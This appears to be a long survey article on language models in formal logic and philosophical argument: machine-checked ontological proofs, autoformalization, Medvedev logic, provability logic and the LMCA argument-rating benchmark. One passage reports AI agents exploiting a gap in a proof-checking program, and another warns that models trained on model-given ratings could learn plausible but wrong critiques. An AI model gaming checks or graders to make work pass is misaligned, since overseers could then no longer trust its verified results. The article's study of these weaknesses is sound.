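- Does this also follow if we keep Gödel's definition of essence, and instead say that a property can necessarily imply others only if something in some world has it? And are all of a being's essences then equivalent?
- If Scott's axioms include Gödel's axiom about combining properties instead of "being God-like is positive", must a God-like being exist?

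In September 2026 Benzmüller published proofs that the answer to all three is yes, and that no condition on accessibility is needed. The proofs were surprisingly short because the axiom about combining properties has a loophole. Under that axiom, if every property in a collection is positive, so is the property of having all of them, but the axiom allows the collection to differ from world to world.

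Suppose a collection of properties is empty in any world without a God-like being, and includes both "God-like" and "not God-like" in any world with one. Everything trivially has all the properties in an empty collection, and nothing can have two contradictory properties. So something has every property in the collection exactly when its world has no God-like being.

Suppose that some world has no God-like being. That world's collection is empty, so every member is trivially positive, and "there is no God-like being" is a positive property in that world. This property necessarily implies not being God-like, so not being God-like must also be positive. But being God-like is positive, which is a contradiction, so every world must contain a God-like being.

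Benzmüller thought this settled the questions too easily to be convincing, since Gödel's phrase "any number of summands" need not include zero. He therefore restricted the axiom to collections with at least two different properties and proved the answers again. In the version that keeps Gödel's definition of essence, the restricted axiom made a God-like being impossible, so that version needed another change.

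The embedding also caused a problem because higher-order logic can refer to a particular world, as in "being at world *w*", but the modal language of the argument can't. A proof that uses such a term, called a nominal, may prove something that doesn't follow in the modal logic itself. In the version with Gödel's definition of essence, for example, nominals make it possible to prove that there is only one world. Benzmüller had proofs for the S4 questions within a day of giving a talk about them in July 2026, but he held them back because they seemed to depend on nominals.

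Claude helped Benzmüller write a program that looks for such terms in proofs. Of the 427 proofs in the earlier article, 313 passed. The other 114 contained terms that automated tools had introduced, and Benzmüller replaced those proofs with ones that passed. He developed the Lean version and parts of the Isabelle version "in continuous interaction" with Claude, which also helped draft the paper. This makes it hard to say which ideas came from Claude. Benzmüller checked all the claims and takes responsibility for them.

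An earlier version of the paper conjectured that nobody could exploit a gap in the program's checks. Björn Lindheim, working with a system of Claude Opus 5.5 agents, exploited it by proving a sentence with a nominal in a place the program didn't examine. Benzmüller corrected the program and added a stricter check, which all the results in the paper pass. Within days, Lindheim's system had also answered several of the paper's open questions, in Lean files that pass both checks.

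Both Isabelle and Lean accept Benzmüller's theorems, so a bug in one of the two programs is unlikely to have produced a false result. The two versions share the same reading of Gödel, however, so their agreement is no evidence that the reading is right. The checking program has its own tests, which in Isabelle include 45 terms it must flag and 43 it must not. The mistakes people found were in the test for what counts as a modal proof, a notion Benzmüller had to define himself.

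### Translating arguments with language models

Benzmüller and Scott knew exactly what they wanted their axioms to mean. A language model that writes axioms from an ordinary text is doing autoformalization. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 81 papers, defines this as automatic translation from an informal text into a formal language that preserves the text's meaning by some standard. It distinguishes this standard from a validation criterion, which is a test that a computer can run in its place. A formula can pass the test and still mean something different from the text.

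Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, review systems that translate English into first-order logic. A full system would work roughly like this:

1. **Choose a vocabulary.** The language model lists the predicates and names it needs, says what each one means, and adds any background assumptions.
2. **Translate.** It writes a formula for each sentence with that vocabulary.
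3. **Check the grammar.** A program tests whether the formulas are well formed and returns error messages, which the language model uses to try again.
4. **Check the meaning.** Another language model compares the formulas with the text, or the system translates them back into English and looks for differences.
5. **Reason.** A theorem prover works out what follows.

Most systems do the first two steps at once and never state what their symbols mean. But the choice of symbols affects which conclusions can follow, as it does for "Ann runs quickly". A system that translates "every student passed some exam" with a single predicate, "passed-some-exam", can't combine the result with facts about a particular exam.

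Researchers have used several measures of whether a translation is faithful, and each has a weakness:

| Measure | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Whether the formula looks like a reference formula | Equivalent formulas can look very different |
| Logical equivalence | Whether the formula and the reference are true in exactly the same situations | Both must use the same vocabulary, and a near miss scores zero |
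| Partial equivalence | How often the two agree when one ignores "all" and "some" | "All" and "some" are probably the hardest part |
| Known conclusions | Whether a prover reaches the right verdict about what follows | Wrong formulas can still give the right verdict |

Brunello and colleagues recommend giving the language model the vocabulary and testing for logical equivalence. Under those conditions, the best reasoning models translate single sentences well, which agrees with o3's 94% for translation on LogicSkills. Current accuracy is hard to summarise in one figure because studies define the task differently and the standard answers contain errors. In FOLIO, a widely used set of short stories with formulas written by experts, enough formulas were ambiguous or wrong to distort the scores.

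Translating a whole theory is much harder. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, turned a logic textbook into Lean and made a test from 327 of its definitions, theorems and examples. Each language model received a passage to translate, along with the Lean definitions it depends on and the names to use. The best of 17 models matched the reference 20.3% of the time. This probably understates what language models can do, since the check can reject a correct alternative and developers have since released stronger models. Still, most of the strongest models' failed translations compiled but meant something else. When the models could recompile and revise a whole subsection, more of their answers compiled, but no more were right.

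One of the mistakes that Feng and colleagues found while building the test shows how this happens. A logician can prove that everything has a property by proving it for an arbitrary thing, as long as the name used for that thing appears nowhere in the assumptions. An AI agent wrote this rule in Lean without that condition, which the textbook gives at the end of a long definition. The resulting rule would let one infer "everyone is wise" from "Socrates is wise". Lean accepted it because definitions don't need proof. Later the agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that depended on the rule, and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert found the missing condition.

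### How a correct proof can support the wrong claim

Philosophical premises are often ambiguous in ways that no compiler would notice. Take the premise "if God knows that Jones will lie tomorrow, then Jones must lie tomorrow". Let K mean that God knows that Jones will lie, and L that Jones lies. The premise could mean either of these:

- **□(K → L):** it can't happen that God knows that Jones will lie and Jones doesn't lie.
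- **K → □L:** if God knows that Jones will lie, then Jones can't avoid lying.

The sentence "If it is known that Jones will act, then necessarily he will act" can be translated as □(K → L) or as K → □L, where K stands for "it is known that Jones will act" and L for "Jones will act". Nearly everyone accepts □(K → L), because nobody can know something false. K → □L is a controversial claim about freedom. If a language model translates the sentence as K → □L and adds the premise K, then □L follows in one line, and Isabelle or Lean will accept the proof. A reader who agreed with the English sentence may then think that a computer has proved that Jones isn't free.

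□L doesn't follow from □(K → L) and K. One countermodel has two worlds, each accessible from itself and from the other. In the actual world, God knows that Jones will lie, and Jones lies. In the other world, Jones tells the truth, and God knows that he will. Both premises are true in the actual world, but □L is false there. To derive □L, a fatalist would need another assumption, such as that God's knowledge is itself necessary (□K).

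A system that keeps revising its translation until the proof compiles would tend to choose K → □L, because that reading makes the argument valid, and so would favour stronger premises than the author defended. One precaution is to settle on the translation before looking for a proof, and to show the author both readings in plain English.

This danger depends partly on whether language models can tell what an argument's premises and conclusion are. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested this on arguments from encyclopedia articles about consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The models had to supply either the conclusion or the premises. One argument concerns a machine that would guarantee a lifetime of pleasure but cut you off from reality. If only pleasure and pain mattered, refusing the machine would be irrational. Refusing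 isn't irrational, so pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

Twelve language models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. F1 is high only when a model finds most of the expected claims and adds few others. Much of the shortfall came from the instructions. When the prompt stated how many premises to list, Claude Opus 4.5's score for finding premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66. When the models had to supply a conclusion, removing the source text barely lowered their scores and often raised them, so they were probably recalling well-known arguments. The scores are uncertain because another language model marked the answers and agreed only moderately with a human. No human experts took the test, so there is no expert score for comparison.

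This test didn't ask for formulas or proofs, and the translation tests above used short stories, logic exercises and a textbook instead of philosophers' arguments. So none of them measures how often a language model can turn a philosophical argument into a faithful, machine-checked proof. Benzmüller and colleagues report that language models write useful first drafts for their students, but this is an impression from teaching.

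### Medvedev logic

Translation is less of a problem when the question is already about a formal system, and language models have contributed to new results on such questions. For example, in *Medvedev Logic Is Not Decidable. It Is Π⁰₁-Complete. Who Would Have Guessed?*, Pawlowski (2026) answered the question of whether a logic that the mathematician Yuri Medvedev introduced in 1962 is decidable.

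Medvedev called it the logic of finite problems. The idea, which goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov, is to treat formulas as problems instead of claims. Solving "A and B" means solving both, solving "A or B" means solving at least one, and solving "if A then B" means having a method that turns any solution of A into a solution of B.

Pawlowski uses a later definition in terms of worlds, which are the nonempty subsets of a finite set of possibilities. We can think of each world as a state of information that lists the possibilities still open. Learning more means moving to a smaller subset, and whatever is true in a state stays true as one learns more. "Not P" is true in a state if P isn't true there and can't become true later.

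Suppose there are two possibilities, *a* and *b*, and P is true only when *a* alone is left. While both are open, P isn't true, and neither is "not P", because P could still become true. So "P or not P" fails. A formula belongs to Medvedev logic if it is true in every state for every finite set of possibilities, whatever its letters stand for.

A logic is decidable if some program can always tell, in a finite time, whether a formula belongs to it. For Medvedev logic, it is easy to write a program that identifies the formulas that don't belong. The program looks for a countermodel in sets of one possibility, then two, then three, and so on, and it will eventually find one if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends.

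Pawlowski set out to prove that the logic is decidable, with a lot of help from generative AI systems. The partial results eventually suggested the opposite, so he tried to prove that instead. The proof has three main steps:

1. **From programs to tiles.** A known theorem turns any computer program into a finite set of square tiles, with rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The tiles can fill some finite grid whose opposite edges join up exactly when the program eventually halts.
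2. **From tiles to formulas.** Pawlowski's construction turns the tiles into a formula that has a countermodel exactly when the tiles can fill such a grid.
3. **Back to programs.** The formula therefore belongs to Medvedev logic exactly when the program runs forever. If we could decide Medvedev logic, we could decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

Pawlowski's theorem implies that no system of axioms and rules that a computer could check can prove all and only the valid formulas of Medvedev logic. This is stronger than undecidability, because first-order logic is also undecidable, yet every valid argument in it has a proof.

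The AI systems, which included several Claude models and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, supplied the idea of using tiles, the initial construction and sketches of the proof. Pawlowski reconstructed and revised them. With AI help, he also formalized the new part of the proof, the link between tiles and formulas, in Lean. The results about halting are not in Lean because he couldn't reconstruct them for a kind of machine slightly different from the one in Lean's standard library. This gap matters little because the results are standard. Pawlowski describes his knowledge of Lean as basic, but Lean checks the steps whoever writes them. A reader still has to confirm that the definitions, which are fairly short, match Medvedev logic.

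The theorem leaves open whether these states of information capture what it is to solve a problem. The logic coincides with part of inquisitive logic, which studies questions, and this is some evidence that it is a natural one. Different definitions of computability agree in a similar way, although only a few definitions agree here. There is also a new reason for doubt, since someone who thinks that people reason about problems by following rules could argue that they aren't using a logic that no set of rules can capture. Another philosopher could reply that people only use part of it.

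### Provability logic

In provability logic, □P means that a mathematical theory, such as one of arithmetic, can prove P. Many modal logics include the principle "if □P, then P", but the theory can't always prove this about itself. If P is a contradiction, the principle means that the theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Robert Solovay later proved that the theorems of a modal logic called GL are exactly the general principles that such a theory can prove about its own proofs.

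*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) presents Lean proofs of Gödel's two incompleteness theorems and Solovay's theorem. Other researchers had checked versions of Gödel's theorems by computer since 1986, but Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier version that was complete and stayed entirely within arithmetic. The three main proofs contained no AI-generated code when Saitou and Noguchi first completed them, in 2024 and 2025, but AI systems helped with some other proofs in modal and provability logic.

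Even here, the theorem's meaning depends on which arithmetical formula the theory uses to express "P is provable". The obvious choice is "there is a proof of P". J. Barkley Rosser used a different formula, roughly "there is a proof of P, and no smaller number encodes a proof of not-P". If the theory is consistent, the two formulas are true of exactly the same sentences. But the theory can prove that no contradiction is provable in Rosser's sense, because it proves the contradiction's negation and can verify that no smaller number encodes a proof of the contradiction. A proof assistant would accept that theorem too, and someone who read only its name might think it refuted Gödel. To avoid this confusion, Saitou and Noguchi list the conditions that a provability formula may satisfy and prove that the standard formula satisfies those that Gödel's theorem needs.

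## How well language models judge informal philosophical arguments

Philosophers rarely write their arguments in a form that Lean or Isabelle could check, and a computer check would not show whether the premises are true. Ordinary philosophical prose also has no answer key, so Cooper and colleagues test language models on it by having experts grade arguments instead of conclusions. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs short texts that defend a position with critiques of those texts. Experts and a language model each rate the critiques, and the model scores well if its ratings are close to the experts'.

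### Why grade arguments?

The method's first premise is that people can evaluate an argument about a contested topic more reliably than its conclusion, especially if they know the context and rate one aspect at a time. The second is that evaluating arguments helps people reach better conclusions.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the first premise with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Suppose Alice defends it. Bob could reply that it gives the wrong answer in cases like the trolley problem, where people seem to care about more than consequences, or that it breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Whatever we think of utilitarianism, we can say that the trolley objection is more central, and that a careful version of the infinity objection is harder to dispute. We can also say that the infinity objection hardly matters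 if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

They also point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but that both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments.

The second premise has less support. Cooper and colleagues observe that people construct and weigh arguments to reach conclusions, but people might do that even if it didn't help much. In Newcomb's problem, both sides know each other's arguments well and still disagree about what to do. So a language model could judge every argument well without being able to tell which side is right. It would still be useful for throwing out bad arguments, which is a large part of the work in a debate with hundreds of papers.

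### What the experts rate

There are two versions of the dataset, one from the original paper and one that Cooper and colleagues described in August 2026.

| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position texts | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques that Emery Cooper rated | 946 | 1,445 |

In the 2025 version, 168 of the position texts came from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. A short text and critique took an expert roughly 5 to 15 minutes to rate, on seven scales from 0 to 1:

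| Scale | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How bad would it be for the position if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader tell exactly what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument? |
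| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one point? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

The rubric defines centrality almost mathematically. Suppose a text argues that Z is true if either X or Y is, and that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely. Z is then 75% likely. If X turned out to be false, the probability of Z would fall by a third, to 50%, so a critique that attacks X has a centrality of about 1/3.

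Multiplying a critique's strength by its centrality gives the share of the position that it refutes. Raters start from this product, then adjust for insight, clarity and errors to reach the overall rating.

The product of strength and centrality matters because raters often can't tell whether a critique makes a strong case against a minor claim or a weak case against a major one. One position text praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets them be honest without thinking strategically. The critique describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. Her most honest vote is for both A and B, but if she is sure that C will lose, she should vote only for A. Four raters rated the critique's strength from 0.55 to 0.94. But the rater who gave the highest strength also gave one of the lowest centralities, and all four products were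 between 0.21 and 0.34.

Some of the other rules are debatable. Pointing out that most philosophers reject a view earns no credit for strength, although some people would count expert opinion as evidence. If a position text is ambiguous, raters mostly use the plausible reading that is worst for the critique. Unusual insight might raise a middling critique only from 0.5 to 0.6, which some philosophers would consider too little. The rules make ratings more uniform, but a language model's high score partly reflects how well it follows this rubric.

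### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that no argument can get from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. One of the position texts claims to have found such an argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. According to the text, both premises are factual, since one is about what a person believes and the other is that her beliefs are true.

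One critique mistakenly objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Premise 1 only reports a belief, just as "Aunt Dahlia believes that the earth is flat" is a claim about her, not the earth. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could still accept premise 1.

Another critique is that the "ought" comes from premise 2. For the argument to work, premise 2 must imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it, which is a moral principle.

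| Critique and rater | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: Caspar Oesterheld | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Premise 1: Emery Cooper | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Premise 1: Chi Nguyen | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Premise 1: Claude Opus 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Premise 2: all three experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic language model from 2025, gave the mistaken critique almost full marks. It noted that premise 1 is "grammatically descriptive", which defeats the critique, but then concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and called this a well-known fallacy. Hiding an "ought" in the premises is a common mistake in such arguments, so Opus 4 probably applied a familiar objection without checking whether it fit. Cooper and colleagues say this failure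 is fairly typical, and that showing models worked examples helps them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

The experts' scores aren't perfect either. Both critiques begin with the claim that the argument is valid but doesn't get from "is" to "ought". The experts gave the second critique full marks for correctness, so they must think this claim is true. Yet two of them gave the first critique 0.00 for correctness, which under the rubric means that every statement in it is wrong.

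A philosopher could also question the full marks for strength. If "if" is the material conditional, the plainly factual sentence "Aunt Dahlia has no beliefs about morality" also implies that whenever she believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. So a premise can imply something that looks like a moral principle without being a moral claim. The critique of premise 2 still seems right to me as an objection to this text, but it needs a better account of what makes a premise moral.

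### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 paper ranked language models by how well they ordered critiques of the same text. A model receives no penalty if it puts two critiques in the same order as Cooper. If it reverses them, the penalty is the difference between Cooper's two ratings, so reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of only 0.02. If the model ties them, the penalty is half the difference.

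| Judge | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

Random ratings get about half of the pairs wrong, so a judge that reversed every pair would lose about 0.35. GPT-5 lost less than a quarter of that. The 95% intervals for the top three models were about ±0.016 to ±0.018, too wide to show which was best. All these models are now old.

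A second measure compared the ratings themselves. Half of the loss is the error in the overall rating, and most of the rest is the error in strength times centrality, correctness and clarity. On the mistaken critique of Aunt Dahlia, Opus 4's loss against Cooper's ratings was

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73,

while its average over the dataset was 0.242. GPT-5 had the lowest average, 0.211. Oesterheld's loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139 on the critiques they had both rated, where GPT-5's was 0.208. So GPT-5 was further from Cooper than a colleague was, but not by a huge margin.

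Epoch AI describes the current, simpler score as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The score is 100 if the two sets of ratings, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

One advantage of correlation over squared error is that a model can't improve its result just by giving more cautious scores. Suppose every critique deserves either 0 or 1, and a judge picks the right one 80% of the time, whichever it is. Its average squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it answers 0.2 or 0.8, even though it is right no more often. The correlation is the same in both cases.

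Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a model with the best possible ratings would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. For example, if two experts are equally noisy, their errors are independent, and their ratings correlate at 0.72, a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at √0.72, or about 0.85.

In August 2026 the best language models were still well below 85. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the combined index, 73.6, and LMCA makes up 60% of that index. The other two tests could contribute at most 40 points, so it must have scored at least (73.6 − 40) ÷ 0.6 = 56 on LMCA. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that scores would start to level off near the ceiling in about a year.

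### How far the experts agree

To check the ratings, four experts independently rated 52 critiques of 19 texts, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. Cooper and colleagues told them to change a rating only for reasons to do with the arguments, not because others disagreed.

On the second measure above, the raters' average distance from the final average rating was between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion and between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's was 0.169. In one case the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was, even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is good evidence for the premise that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions.

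The final agreement is weaker evidence, since people who talk for eight hours tend to converge whatever their instructions. Cooper had rechecked most of her ratings alone before she saw anyone else's, which reduced her average distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Some of that reduction was inevitable because her ratings count towards the final average, but it suggests that a second look and a discussion often correct the same mistakes.

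Most of the hard disagreements were about what a text meant or how much a reader should know. In one example, the position is that choosing a deaf embryo in fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. The deaf child would otherwise not have existed, so on this view nobody is worse off and the choice isn't wrong. Many people find the view attractive at first, but there are well-known arguments against it, and the raters didn't always agree on how much these should lower the critique's score.

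Three large disagreements remained after discussion. One was about a critique of the view that only active interference by other people reduces freedom, so poverty does not. According to the critique, it is odd to call someone unfree if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, and the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The critique works only for readers who share its intuition, and they are already close to accepting its conclusion, so rating this kind of argument is not much easier than rating its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues found that this problem caused far less disagreement than differences of interpretation did, and conclude that rating arguments reduces subjectivity without removing it.

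### Weaknesses of the answer key

Cooper's ratings dominate the dataset. The August 2026 version has 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 of its 1,461 critiques have only one rating. If Cooper's were the only rating for a critique like the one about legs, a language model that agreed with the other three experts would lose points. In 2025 the team said it would probably have more critiques rated twice. It added ratings, but the number of critiques grew faster, so the average fell from 1.53 ratings per critique to 1.46.

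The four main raters also work together, and one of the position texts is a blog post by Oesterheld about self-locating beliefs. Comparing colleagues' ratings can reveal one rater's mistakes, but not mistakes they all share. The estimated ceiling of 85 therefore allows for noise but not for a shared bias. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have given different results. They could test this by asking philosophers outside their circle to rate a few hundred critiques with the same rubric.

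A judge may be able to predict a critique's rating from its writing style, because critiques by language models are disproportionately weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. Suppose, for illustration, that half the critiques come from language models and have an average rating of 0.15, the other half come from people and average 0.5, and the standard deviation within each half is 0.25. A judge that gave one score to every machine-written critique and a higher score to every human-written one would reach a correlation of about 0.57 with the ratings, without following any of the arguments.

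Cooper and colleagues hide the source of each critique from the raters, though the raters can often guess it. They also added critiques that their best automated judges disagreed about, and some that those judges had wrongly rated highly, which makes style a less reliable guide. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used only the 763 critiques written by people when it tested versions of the language models Gemma and Qwen on LMCA. This removes differences between human and machine writing, but not between the researchers' own critiques and other people's. The paper also compared the models with only one reference rater.

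A language model that identified a flaw the experts had missed would lose points for it, so even a perfect match with unbiased experts would not guarantee good judgement. Cooper partly guarded against this by rechecking her ratings where she differed most from the strongest models. On the 52 test critiques, though, she felt that seeing the models' judgements added little to checking her work again.

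Experts can also change their standards. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports a study that followed 16 philosophers for three years as they assessed anonymized answers to philosophical questions. As they became more familiar with generative AI and recognized its formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned what the answers lacked, or they may have made their standards stricter because AI had met the old ones. The study is too small to show which. Either way, ratings by the same people in different years might not measure the same thing.

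These weaknesses would matter more if developers used the ratings to train language models. LMCA can already be used to grade new arguments. One model writes a critique of a position text, and a second model rates it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of other critiques of that text. Cooper and colleagues say these ratings are fairly accurate. But a model trained to earn high ratings from another model might learn to write critiques like the one about premise 1, which sounds right and got 0.90 from Opus 4.

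## Whether formal skill and informal judgement rise together in language models

Many language models have taken tests of both formal skill and informal judgement, so we can ask whether the same models do well on both. Cooper and colleagues make this easier by combining their three tests into one score, the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA, which tests models on rating arguments, counts for 60% of the index. DTBench's capability questions about decision theory and ACCoRD's consistency constraints count for 20% each.

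Random guessing scores 0 on the index. Because LMCA's ceiling is about 85, the highest possible score is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1, and scores had risen steadily since late 2024 without levelling off. Developers have released stronger models since.

| Test | Weight | Estimated ceiling | Best scores in August 2026 |
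|---|---|---|---|
| DTBench (decision theory) | 20% | 100 or just below | Close to the ceiling |
| ACCoRD (consistency) | 20% | 100 | Well below the ceiling |
| LMCA (rating arguments) | 60% | About 85 | Well below the ceiling |

If Opus 5 came close to Claude Fable 5's 98% on decision theory, it scored more than 19 of the 20 points on that test and about 54 of the 71 points on the other two.

Whether a program can mark the answers does not by itself explain where language models do well, since a program can mark ACCoRD and the best models still score well below its ceiling. One difference is that a decision theory question contains everything needed to work out the answer, while a consistent answer on ACCoRD has to fit what another copy of the model said in a separate conversation.

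### Where the rankings agree

In the LMCA ranking of about 40 language models, those with greater general ability were mostly better judges of arguments. Newer models usually beat older ones from the same company, and larger models beat smaller ones. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues had some reason to expect otherwise, because developers train models to please users, which can make them agree too easily, and safety training might discourage them from questioning widely accepted ideas.

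Four of those models also took LogicSkills, the logic benchmark by Rabern and colleagues:

| Language model | Countermodels built correctly | Average loss on LMCA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0.146 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 0.118 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 0.111 |
| o3 | 99% | 0.094 |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But Qwen3-32B doesn't seem to fit the pattern. It built 89% of the countermodels, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It isn't in the LMCA ranking, but versions of its relative Qwen3-30B-A3B lost between 0.138 and 0.152, about as much as GPT-4o. This is weak evidence, because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only a small part of its network at a time and is probably weaker than Qwen3-32B.

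The rankings also differed in August 2026. Fable 5's 98% is the best decision theory score that Cooper and colleagues report, but Opus 5 scored higher on the index. If Fable 5 did lead on decision theory, Opus 5 must have done better on rating arguments, on consistency or on both. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many outside benchmarks but not on the index. So a language model's general ability predicts its conceptual reasoning well but not perfectly.

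### General ability as a common cause

A correlation between formal skill and judgement doesn't show that one produces the other. Newer language models have usually had more computing power, more text and better training, which improve almost all their abilities at once. Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen linearly, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Any two scores that rise steadily over the same period will correlate strongly, as height and vocabulary do in children.

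Among Anthropic's models, scores on DTBench's capability questions correlate at 0.97 with the tendency to reject causal decision theory on the benchmark's attitude questions. Release date predicts this tendency almost as well among the company's flagship models, so a better understanding of the theory may not be the reason they reject it. For OpenAI's models, the correlation between capability and attitude is only 0.55.

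Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight whose rankings were unreliable or barely separated the models. A reasoning test and a knowledge test often ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did. If the two kinds of test measured different abilities, two reasoning tests should have agreed with each other more than with a knowledge test.

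They also tried to predict which questions each model would get right. One method gave each model a single ability score for two benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate score for each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test. This was less than the 0.016 improvement for two reasoning tests, so there was no sign that knowledge and reasoning were separate abilities.

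The method can detect a difference where there is one. Cautious models do well on benchmarks that measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and badly on those that measure whether they refuse harmless ones. Using separate scores for these two kinds of benchmark improved the predictions by 0.062.

But these capability benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarization, so the result may not extend to rating philosophical arguments. Across a set of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. DTBench is multiple-choice and LMCA requires numerical ratings, so a difference between a model's scores on the two could partly reflect the format.

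### What would separate the two

Desai and colleagues suggest removing the part of each score that reflects general ability and checking whether what remains still correlates. Suppose, for illustration, that formal skill and judgement each correlate at 0.9 with general ability and at 0.85 with each other. The correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is

(0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.9²) = 0.04 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.21.

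The correlation has dropped from 0.85 to a weak 0.21. With only 20 language models, the 95% interval for the lower figure would run from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the study would need many more models. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so anyone with access to LMCA and a logic benchmark could run both on many of the same models. It would help to do this soon, because once all the leading models score about 98% on decision theory, the remaining differences between their scores will mostly be noise.

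Subtracting a language model's general ability could also subtract some of the effect we are looking for, because skill in logic may be part of that ability.

A training experiment avoids this problem. Researchers would train one copy of a language model on logic and decision theory problems with known answers. They would train a second copy for equally long on something unrelated, because any further training might change how a model rates arguments. After checking that the first copy has improved on new formal problems, they would give both copies LMCA. If only the first copy gets better at rating arguments, formal skill has carried over to judgement.

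### The same language models with and without extended reasoning

The 2025 paper comes closest to a controlled comparison with ten pairs of language models, all of which rated the same critiques. In each pair, one model reasons at length before answering and the other doesn't.

| Language model | Loss without extended reasoning | Loss with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 | −0.004 |
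| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 | −0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 | +0.014 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 | +0.006 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 | −0.011 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 | −0.004 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 | −0.015 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.139 | 0.138 | −0.001 |
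| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 | 0.149 | +0.007 |

Extended reasoning helped in six of the ten pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was about 0.001, compared with a loss of 0.173 for random ratings. Every change was smaller than the 95% margins of error on the individual scores, which were 0.016 to 0.024. A direct test of the differences would be more precise, because both members of a pair rated the same critiques, but any average effect it found would be small.

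Logic gives a very different result. On the QMFOL logic problems, GPT-5.4 scored 60% without reasoning and 97% with it.

Cooper and colleagues found their result a little surprising, because they think longer reasoning can improve ratings. Their best guess is that developers train extended reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

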